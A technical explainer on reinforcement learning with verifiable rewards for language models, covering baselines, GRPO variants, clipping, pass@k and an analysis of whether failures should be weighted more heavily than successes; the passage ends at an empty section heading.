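# How heavily to weight failures when training language models on right-or-wrong rewards

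## How models are trained on right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Before RLVR begins, the model learns to write from a very large body of text. During RLVR, it attempts problems in mathematics, programming and similar fields, and the training procedure adjusts it according to which attempts were correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, Lambert (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the method's first successes. The rest of the industry adopted it soon afterwards.

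The prompt is the text of a problem, and a rollout is one complete answer that the model samples for it, including the reasoning. The verifier is the procedure that marks each rollout 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function on a few known cases. Neither check covers the reasoning. The pass rate p is the probability that a rollout on a given prompt succeeds, and q = 1 − p is the failure rate.

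### One training step

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes a training step in four parts. The procedure draws a batch of prompts, the current model generates a group of complete answers, called rollouts, for each prompt, the verifier marks them, and the procedure updates the model's parameters. In one of the paper's experiments, a batch held 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so one step used 8,192 rollouts.

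A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The update changes each rollout's log-probability in proportion to a number called the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In the methods discussed here, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout fails because of a mistake in the tenth line of algebra, the update therefore also lowers the probability of the nine correct lines before it.

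### REINFORCE and the baseline

The simplest rule for choosing these weights, REINFORCE, follows from asking which change of parameters raises the pass rate fastest. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces rollout y, and R(y) for its reward. The pass rate is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible rollouts. Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is the sum of R(y)∇π(y), and because ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this equals the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over rollouts that the model itself would produce. A group of G sampled rollouts therefore gives an estimate:

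g = (1/G) Σ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

With rewards of 1 and 0, each success has weight 1 and each failure has weight 0. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, since it depends heavily on which few rollouts the model happened to sample. The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward:

g = (1/G) Σ (Rᵢ − b) ∇log π(yᵢ)

Subtracting the baseline b from the reward does not change the average update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇log π(y) is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. The proof assumes that the rollouts come from the current model and that b does not depend on the rollout it is applied to. A well-chosen b reduces the noise in the update. It also brings failures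 into the update, because with b = 0.25 a success has a weight of 0.75 and a failure has a weight of −0.25.

### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Older methods obtained the baseline from a second neural network, often as large as the model in training, which learned to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that network and used the average reward of the group instead. The resulting algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards within the group differ:

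Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division. Their variant is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right":

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The group mean slightly violates the condition on baselines because it includes the reward of the rollout being judged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless, because averaging only the other rollouts just multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), a constant that can be folded into the step size.

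Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With k successes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Under Dr. GRPO, a success gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO divides both numbers by 0.433.

| Group of 8 with 2 successes | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
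|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each success | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| Sum over the 2 successes | +3.46 | +1.50 |
| Sum over the 6 failures | −3.46 | −1.50 |

In both columns, one success weighs three times as much as one failure, and the total weights of the successes and failures cancel. The division rescales the whole group by one factor, so it keeps the relative sample weights the same but changes the prompt weight, which is how much this prompt's update counts relative to updates from other prompts.

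Liu and colleagues call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a question-level difficulty bias. The division weakens a preference for evenly split prompts but does not reverse it. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update on a prompt equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average success direction and the average failure direction. For Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. Both multipliers are largest at an even split. If the two directions differ by the same amount on both prompts, a prompt with one success in eight counts for 66% as much as an evenly split prompt under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook of practical lessons, the division gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. This holds for the odd one out in a group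 that splits seven to one, whose advantage is 2.65 in size against 1 in an even group, but not for the prompt as a whole. That larger advantage is why a rare failure can weigh so much under GRPO. Lambert points out that removing the division may reduce the influence of prompts on which only one rollout finds the answer, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

When all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, their rewards don't differ, so neither formula gives any update. This happens often. At a pass rate of 5%, eight rollouts all fail about two times in three. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that give no update at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, another method based on GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch.

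The original form of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout. Each token in a long failure is therefore penalized less than each token in a short one, and the model can reduce this per-token penalty by writing longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by length. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO, wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, and the case against that division rests partly on the algebra.

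### Clipping, the KL penalty, entropy and old data

GRPO inherits a safeguard called clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier and more general algorithm. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. PPO measures this difference with the ratio ρ, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective for each token is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and a token starts at a probability of 0.10, the objective stops pushing a success's token up once its probability passes 0.12, and stops pushing a failure's token down once its probability falls below 0.08. A failure's token that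 has become more likely still gets the full push down. Every ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping has no effect with one step per batch, which Lambert describes as a common setting. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch and sets the upper and lower limits separately.

A second restraint is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty subtracts a multiple β of the divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. The penalty came from training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so moving far from the reference risks unreliable rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this worry, and they set β to zero. Many later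 reasoning models were also trained without the penalty, which removes one limit on how much the choice of sample weights can change the model.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. For probabilities π(v) over the vocabulary, it is −Σ π(v) log π(v). Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. A model whose entropy has collapsed writes nearly the same answer every time, so sampling more answers gives the verifier little new to mark. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) track entropy on held-out problems throughout training to gauge how varied a model's answers remain.

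Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current model and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. The derivation of REINFORCE assumes on-policy training, but in practice training tends to become off-policy. This happens partly because the model takes repeated steps on one batch. Answers to hard problems can also run to 100,000 tokens, and Lambert describes systems in which some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the model, so the rollouts always come from a slightly older model. The usual correction multiplies each term by the probability ratio. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) instead bases the correction on the sign of the reward, leaving successes uncorrected and capping the ratio at 1 for failures.

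### Pass@k

How good a trained model looks depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts on a prompt succeeds, averaged over prompts. Generating exactly k rollouts and checking for a success gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sampled n = 200 rollouts per problem, counted the c successes, and computed

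pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-rollout subsets that contain no success at all. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is biased. For a prompt with a pass rate of one half, the true pass@2 is 0.75, but with n = 2 the obvious formula yields 0, 0.75 or 1 depending on the draw, and these average 0.625. The estimator of Chen and colleagues averages exactly 0.75.

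Two hypothetical models show why k matters. Model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the other 40%. Model B has a 0.8 probability of solving each problem in one half of the set on a given attempt, and a 0.05 probability for each problem in the other half.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 99.7% |

A is better for a user who reads only the first answer, while B is better for someone who can sample a hundred answers and check them with a verifier. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off within a single model when they varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A temperature of 0.2 was best for one attempt, and 0.8 was best for a hundred. Researchers often treat pass@k at large k as a measure of diversity, though how well it measures diversity is debatable.

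### How hard should a failure push?

The remaining question is whether one success and one failure on the same prompt should push equally hard. The sample weights w_S and w_F are the sizes of the push from one success and from one failure. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both fix the ratio of w_S to w_F at q to p, which is three to one in the group of eight above and one to one only when half of the rollouts succeed. This ratio results from subtracting the mean, and a trainer can choose a different one.

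Researchers have proposed four ways to weight failures. The first is to amplify them, as Zhu and colleagues propose, arguing that pushing down wrong answers improves a model without narrowing the range of other answers it might give. The second is to reduce their weight, so that successes drive most of the learning and failures serve mainly as a mild correction. The third is to weight failures by their rarity, so that a failure counts heavily on a prompt the model nearly always solves and lightly on one it nearly always gets wrong. The fourth is to try to identify which failures are worth penalizing, rather than weight them all alike.

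## What reweighting successes and failures can change

Amplifying failures, damping them and weighting them by rarity are all ways of choosing w_S and w_F. As long as the rollouts come from the current model, that choice can change only the length of the average update on a prompt, not its direction.

### Why the average update keeps its direction

Let g_S be the average of ∇log π(y) over the successes on a prompt, and g_F the average over the failures. A fraction p of the rollouts succeed and a fraction q fail, so the average over all rollouts is p·g_S + q·g_F. This average is zero, which is also why a baseline has no effect on the average update. Therefore

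p·g_S = −q·g_F

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average REINFORCE update is p·g_S, so this is the gradient of the pass rate, ∇p. The equation shows that −q·g_F is the same gradient. Training only on failures, by making them less likely, therefore gives the same average update as training only on successes, by making them more likely.

With a weight of w_S on each success and −w_F on each failure, the average update is

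w_S·p·g_S − w_F·q·g_F = (w_S + w_F)∇p

Weights of 3 and 1 give 4∇p, and so do weights of 1 and 3.

The result requires all successes on a prompt to share one weight and all failures to share another. A method that penalizes some failures more than others breaks this condition and can change the direction of the update. Weights that vary with the pass rate meet the condition on each prompt, but they also change how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

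Choosing the two weights also amounts to choosing a baseline and a step size. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline b gives successes a weight of 1 − b and failures a weight of b. Any success weight w_S and failure weight w_F are equivalent to a baseline of w_F/(w_S + w_F) with a step w_S + w_F times as long. For example, weighting successes by 1 and failures by 3 is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.75 and a step four times as long. The baseline is 0 in positive-only training, 1 in negative-only training, and p in Dr. GRPO. The dispute about failures is therefore partly an old dispute about baselines, and results from the literature on baselines apply to it.

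### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a problem. A is right and has probability 0.5, B is right and has probability 0.1, and C is wrong and has probability 0.4. The model stores one number for each answer, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. With a step size of 1, raising the log-probability of a sampled answer raises its logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers each other answer's logit by that answer's own probability. Lowering the log-probability reverses the signs. One rollout therefore changes the logits of A, B and C as follows.

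| Rollout | Chance | Positive-only training | Negative-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.50, −0.10, −0.40 | no change |
| B | 0.1 | −0.50, +0.90, −0.40 | no change |
| C | 0.4 | no change | +0.50, +0.10, −0.60 |
| Average | | +0.20, +0.04, −0.24 | +0.20, +0.04, −0.24 |

Positive-only and negative-only training agree on average but differ in their individual steps. When the model samples A, positive-only training makes B less likely, even though B is also right. B recovers only when the model samples it, which is rare but causes a large jump. Negative-only training never makes B less likely, because each sample of C raises the probability of both A and B. B is missing from 43% of groups of eight rollouts, and in nearly all of those groups positive-only training makes B less likely.

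Under both methods, the average update raises A's logit by 0.16 more than B's, so A's lead grows and B's share of the right answers shrinks. B still becomes more likely in absolute terms under negative-only training, whereas under positive-only training it can disappear by chance.

In a real language model, complete answers share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so pushing down one failure can also lower the probability of a similar success. The equation for the average update still holds, but single steps may not have the simple effects they have in the table.

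### Where the weights make a difference

A trainer applies an estimate of the average update from a few rollouts, and the weights determine how noisy that estimate is. In the three-answer example, the variance of the update from one rollout, summed over the three logits, is 0.233 for positive-only training and 0.149 for negative-only training. Using the pass rate of 0.6 as the baseline reduces the variance to 0.043.

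The pass rate is close to the best choice here, though not in general. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the formula for the baseline with the least variance:

b* = E[R‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

Here s is the gradient ∇log π(y) of a rollout y, and E is an average over rollouts. The formula gives an average reward in which rollouts with larger gradients count for more. In the example it comes to 0.57. It equals the pass rate only if gradient size is uncorrelated with reward. Han and Hu point out that the two are usually correlated in language models, since longer answers have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

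The mean reward can even be a worse baseline than none. *ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing variance in RLVR, shows this in a problem with one right answer, one wrong answer and a single parameter. Subtracting the mean reward increases the variance once the pass rate, p, exceeds two thirds. At a pass rate of 0.9, the variance is 64 times as high as with no baseline. The baseline that minimizes variance in this problem is 1 − p, which gives a rare failure a small weight, while the mean gives it a large one. The example is limited evidence about language models, because it has only one way to fail and they have many. But it does show that reducing variance is not by itself a reason to weight rare failures heavily.

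The weights also affect the step size. Moving from weights of 1 and 1 to weights of 1 and 3 doubles the average update, so an experiment that keeps the learning rate fixed compares two step sizes as well as two ways of treating failures. This matters less with Adam, a very common optimizer, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a constant factor. If the objective includes a KL penalty, larger reward weights also make the penalty relatively weaker.

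The equation no longer holds when the trainer takes several steps on one batch. Suppose the first step moves the three-answer model from probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the trainer then reuses the old rollouts without correction. The average update is now (+0.14, +0.04, −0.18) for positive-only training and (+0.24, +0.04, −0.28) for negative-only training. These updates point in different directions, and subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.10, 0, +0.10), which is the old probabilities minus the new ones. Training on successes therefore also pulls the model back towards the one that generated the rollouts, while training on failures also pushes it away.

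Stale data has the same effect, and so do small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call the extra term drift. Multiplying each rollout by its full probability ratio removes the drift, so a baseline again leaves the average update unchanged. But these ratios can become very large, so trainers clip or cap them. Han and Hu, and Le Roux and colleagues (2025) in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that adding a constant to every reward then generally changes the average update. PPO's clipping can also unbalance successes and failures, because it limits them differently.

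If this account is right, positive-only and negative-only training should perform about equally well when the trainer takes one step per batch on fresh rollouts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports such an experiment on science problems. Each run made 496 updates, one per batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each. Setting the baseline to 0 or to 1 gave accuracy comparable to standard GRPO, both with 8 training problems and with 1,024. The runs were short and the models small, and models with similar accuracy on single attempts could still differ in the variety of their answers. Still, the result fits the equation well and suggests that reweighting alone is unlikely to produce large gains in strictly on-policy training.

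### Committal and non-committal baselines

Errors from noise in one step may not average out over later steps, because each update changes which rollouts the model samples next. For example, if a problem has two right answers, each at 50%, and no wrong ones, the average update is zero under any weights. But if the model samples the first answer and positive-only training takes a step of size 1, that answer's probability rises to 73%, and the next sample will probably reinforce it again. With the mean reward as the baseline, every advantage is zero, so the model does not change.

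Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this feedback in bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the update raises the probability of whatever action the agent just took, which they call committal behavior. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the update lowers the probability of the last action and raises the others. This non-committal behavior keeps entropy high for longer.

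To separate the effect from variance, Chung and colleagues compared baselines at equal distances above and below b*, the baseline with the least variance. Such baselines have the same variance because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. The test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose the best action only about 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time. They ran the problem 15 times with each baseline. With b* − ½, the agent settled quickly on one action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With b* + ½, every run ended at the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs with b* also got stuck on a worse action. The average reward worked as a baseline too, despite its higher variance.

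They also proved that, on one problem with three actions, an agent using the least noisy baseline, b*, has a positive probability of converging to the wrong action, while an agent using a noisier baseline converges to the best action with probability 1. The failure can happen when b* is below the reward of the second-best action, because each time the agent picks that action, it becomes more likely to pick it again.

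Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, made the idea precise with a quantity called the committal rate. Suppose the agent samples the same action a at every step. The committal rate is the largest power α for which the total probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵅ, where t is the number of steps.

An agent can get stuck on a bad action if it commits at a rate faster than 1, meaning that its chance of sampling any other action shrinks faster than 1/t, while an agent that commits no faster than this will eventually try something else. For example, if the chance of sampling another action at step t is 1/t², starting from the second step, the probability of never sampling one is the product of all the terms 1 − 1/t², which is one half. If the chance is 1/t, the probability of reaching step T without sampling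 another action is 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows.

Without a baseline, the update that Mei and colleagues studied has an infinite committal rate, because 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially. With the average reward as the baseline, the rate is exactly 1. Once the agent almost always chooses a, its average reward is almost the reward of a, so the advantage of a is close to zero and repeating it changes little. They prove that with this baseline the agent reaches the best action with probability 1. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. But reaching the best action can take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions, the agent started with a probability of 0.88 on an action worth 0.95 and needed about eight million steps to move to one worth 0.97. *CoRPO* (2025) applies this view of baselines, as a control on how aggressive updates are, to language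 models.

These results apply less directly to language models than they may seem to, because the main theorems are about natural policy gradient. In these problems, that method divides each step by the probability of the sampled action, so it takes huge steps on rare actions. Chung and colleagues saw similar behavior in experiments with ordinary policy gradient, but they proved that it converges when there are only two actions.

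Right-or-wrong rewards also keep the model from getting trapped on a wrong answer. An agent can get trapped on a bad action only if sampling it produces a positive advantage. In the proofs, this happens because the baseline is negative or because the bad action still earns some reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline between 0 and 1, a sampled failure never gets a positive advantage. Chung and colleagues show that with one right and one wrong answer, any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the right one. The model can still commit to one right answer and lose the others, like B in the example above. Heavier weights on failures make this less likely by changing the noise, so the benefit should shrink as groups grow. With 16 rollouts instead of eight, the chance that B fails to appear drops from 43% to 19%.

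### Positive and negative mass

Methods for training on right-or-wrong rewards differ in several respects at once, which makes them hard to compare. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, describe each method by two numbers. The positive mass m_S is the combined weight of all the successes on a prompt, and the negative mass m_F is the combined weight of all the failures:

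m_S = w_S·p and m_F = w_F·q

The update is then m_S·g_S − m_F·g_F. Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' method, multiplies the weight of successes by a number λ below 1 and leaves failures at full weight. The last column of the table below follows from the equation for the average update.

| Method | Rewards | m_S | m_F | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 and 0 | p | 0 | ∇p |
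| REINFORCE | +1 and −1 | p | q | 2∇p |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | +1 and −1 | λp | q | (1 + λ)∇p |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 and 0 | pq | pq | ∇p |
| GRPO | either | √(pq) | √(pq) | ∇p/√(pq) |

In some methods, the weight on successes and failures depends on whether a failure earns 0 or −1. Decugis and colleagues state that their table uses rewards of 1 and 0, but they list a negative mass of q for both REINFORCE and Weighted-REINFORCE, which is correct only with rewards of +1 and −1. If a failure earns 0, both methods ignore it and the negative mass is zero. The choice doesn't affect GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference, but Dr. GRPO's masses double with rewards of +1 and −1.

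Successes and failures can have equal weights but unequal masses. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 weights every rollout equally, but the failures have nine times the mass of the successes because there are nine times as many of them. On the same prompt, GRPO gives each side a mass of 0.3, while Weighted-REINFORCE with λ = 0.1 gives successes a mass of 0.01 and failures 0.9, a ratio of 1 to 90. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, the same λ gives nearly equal masses of 0.09 and 0.1. A fixed penalty on failures therefore acts mostly on hard prompts.

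Methods also differ widely in the overall scale of their gradients. Decugis and colleagues measured gradients from 0.04 to 2.82 times the size of those from GRPO with only the mean subtracted. To compare how fast entropy fell, they adjusted each method's learning rate so that scale would not account for the result.

Their theoretical explanation of entropy loss is less convincing. They derive a formula in which the change in entropy after one step includes a term proportional to (m_S − m_F) times the current entropy, and they conclude that an excess of positive mass speeds up the collapse. As written, the term has the opposite sign, so an excess of positive mass would raise entropy. More seriously, the term should not be there at all, because adding a constant to every advantage changes m_S − m_F but does not change the average on-policy update or its effect on entropy. In the three-answer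 example, positive-only and negative-only training lower entropy at the same initial rate, 0.017 per unit of step size, although their mass differences are +0.6 and −0.4.

The error is in the proof step that replaces a product of two average gradients with the average of the advantage times the log-probability. Adding a constant to the advantage changes this average but not the original product. Decugis and colleagues did find that entropy tracked the balance between successes and failures in their training runs. But those runs used PPO clipping and asynchronous rollouts, and either could produce such a link without the term in their formula.

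## The case for amplifying failures

Most of the evidence for amplifying failures comes from Zhu and colleagues, who split RLVR into encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones, then trained models on each half alone. Models that learned only from their failures did about as well on a single attempt as models trained with GRPO or PPO. They also kept the ability they had before RLVR to solve hard problems over many attempts. Models that learned only from their successes lost part of that ability.

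### Training on successes alone and on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two Alibaba models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and specializes in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model. They used the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each batch held 1,024 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 8,192 rollouts. The reward was +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The positive-only and negative-only runs each learned from only part of the batch, while GRPO and PPO used all of it.

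The proposed method, Weighted-REINFORCE, multiplies successes by λ = 0.1, so one failure weighs ten times as much as one success at every pass rate. GRPO reaches that ratio only on prompts with a pass rate of about 91%. The ratio corresponds to a baseline of 0.91, just below the baseline of 1 for negative-only training.

Zhu and colleagues tested the mathematics model by sampling 256 rollouts per problem on three benchmarks: the MATH test set (5,000 problems), AIME 2025 (30 problems from a difficult American competition) and AMC23 (40 problems from an easier one). The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

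| Method | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=256 | AIME, k=1 | AIME, k=256 | AMC, k=1 | AMC, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

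On MATH, negative-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without rewarding right answers, and it left pass@256 unchanged. Positive-only training raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. At four attempts, the positive-only model already scored below the base model, 81.6% to 83.7%. GRPO fell in between, matching the base model's 88.4% at eight attempts and trailing it with more.

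Zhu and colleagues write that negative-only training improves on the base model across the whole range of k, but their figures show the two models tying on MATH at 128 and 256 attempts, and both solving every AMC23 problem at 256. At large k, the penalties mostly did no harm, and the negative-only model solved more problems than the base model only on AIME. Positive-only training has the best pass@1 on both AIME and AMC23, so these results give little reason to prefer penalties for someone who reads only the first answer.

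On the MATH test problems, the negative-only model's entropy stayed close to the base model's throughout training. Entropy dropped quickly under positive-only training and declined more gradually under GRPO and PPO. The positive-only model's accuracy rose fastest at the start but levelled off early, and the other methods overtook it. On the training problems, it had the largest share of problems solved in all eight attempts, which Zhu and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting to the right answers it had already seen.

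The experiment with Qwen3-4B tested whether training could bring out abilities the model already had. Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or skip that reasoning (non-thinking mode). Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, so they knew it had abilities it was not using. In thinking mode, the untrained model scores 94.5% on MATH with one attempt and 97.8% with 64. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and it made pass@k considerably worse on MATH and AMC23.

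This is strong evidence against learning from successes alone. It is weaker evidence for amplifying failures, because GRPO, which gives the successes and failures on a prompt equal total weight, did just as well as negative-only training on this model.

### What a penalty does to the next token

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by working out how a single update changes the model's choice of the next token. Let π(y) be the probability of the token y that the model actually wrote. If the rollout fails, their formula changes the logits by

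−π(y)(1 − π(y)) for the token y

+π(y)π(v) for every other token v

Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It writes A, and the rollout fails. A's logit falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, B's rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and C's rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. B's increase is three times C's because B was three times as likely. If the rollout succeeds, all the signs reverse.

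Zhu and colleagues draw three conclusions from the formula. First, the factor 1 − π(y) makes the penalty small when the model is nearly certain of a token. A failed solution contains a lot of ordinary grammar and routine algebra, and the penalty barely lowers the probability of a token that starts at 0.99. Second, the probability that a penalized token loses goes mainly to alternatives that already had relatively high probability, so the model relies more on what it learned before RLVR. Third, a prompt that the model always solves causes no further updates, because it produces no failures to penalize.

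They contrast this with an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the model directly for spreading out its probabilities. On the same three tokens, the gradient of the entropy lowers A's logit by 0.23 and raises B's by 0.09 and C's by 0.14. The least likely token gets the largest increase, whether or not it makes any sense in context. A penalty on A favors B instead. (All the training runs did include a very small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.0001.)

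The last of the three conclusions also applies to GRPO, which stops updating on a prompt once every rollout succeeds. Positive-only training, however, keeps raising the probability of whichever right answers the model samples, and Weighted-REINFORCE does the same at a tenth of the strength.

A larger problem is that the formula describes a different update from the one used in training. The formula is the gradient of the probability π, but the loss that Zhu and colleagues give for their training runs uses the ratio of π to π_old, the token's probability under the model that generated the rollout. On the first update of a batch, the two probabilities are equal, so dividing by π_old cancels the factor π(y). The sampled token's logit then changes by −(1 − π(y)) and every other token's by +π(v), the same update as in REINFORCE.

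| Penalized token | Change in the logits of A, B, C from the gradient of π | Change from the ratio used in training |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | −0.24, +0.18, +0.06 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |
| B (0.3) | +0.18, −0.21, +0.03 | +0.60, −0.70, +0.10 |
| C (0.1) | +0.06, +0.03, −0.09 | +0.60, +0.30, −0.90 |

The two columns differ most for unlikely tokens. C gets the smallest penalty of the three under the gradient of π, but the largest in the actual training. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 rather than 0.0099, a hundred times larger. Nearly certain tokens are still protected after the correction, since a token at 0.99 gets a penalty of only 0.01.

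The correction matters for the claim about diversity, because a penalty spreads out the model's choices when it falls on the most likely token and narrows them when it falls on an unlikely one. With a step size of 1, a penalty on A changes the three probabilities to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.98. A penalty on C instead changes them to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, and the entropy falls to 0.69. Some methods for choosing among failures limit the penalty on unlikely tokens for this reason.

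Even when the favorite token takes the penalty, the likelier alternatives gain a disproportionate share of the probability it loses, and unlikely ones stay unlikely. The alternatives' logits rise in proportion to their old probabilities, but probabilities depend exponentially on logits. After the penalty on A, B's probability has risen by 0.14 and C's by only 0.02, a ratio of seven to one, though B was only three times as likely as C before.

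The missing factor does come back in the average. The model writes C only one time in ten, so a penalty of 0.9 each time averages out to 0.09, the figure in the first column. But the original formula still doesn't explain why positive-only and negative-only training behaved so differently. When the rollouts come from the current model, the two have the same average update, so the difference must come from something the average leaves out, such as the noise in single steps, and in single steps the formula gives the wrong size for unlikely tokens.

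Several features of the training setup are better candidate explanations. Negative-only training implies a high baseline, which is non-committal in Chung and colleagues' sense, so the model is slower to settle on the right answers it samples first. The rollouts were also slightly out of date for much of the training, because Zhu and colleagues updated the model on mini-batches of 256, or at least four times per batch of 1,024 prompts. After the first update, positive-only training pulls the model back towards the older version that generated the rollouts, while negative-only training pushes it further away.

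Answer length may also have played a part. The objective Zhu and colleagues give divides each rollout's loss by T, the number of tokens in the rollout. Successes of different lengths then have different weights, and the average updates of positive-only and negative-only training are no longer equal. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the average of (1/T)∇log π(y) over all rollouts, which is the gradient of the average value of 1/T. Following that gradient makes answers shorter. So if the code matches the written objective, positive-only training favors shorter answers than negative-only training does, whether or not they are correct. The untrained Qwen3-4B does best when it reasons at length, so a preference for short answers could partly explain why positive-only training failed on it. The published training curves cover accuracy and entropy but not length, which would be needed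 to check this.

### How much the experiment supports

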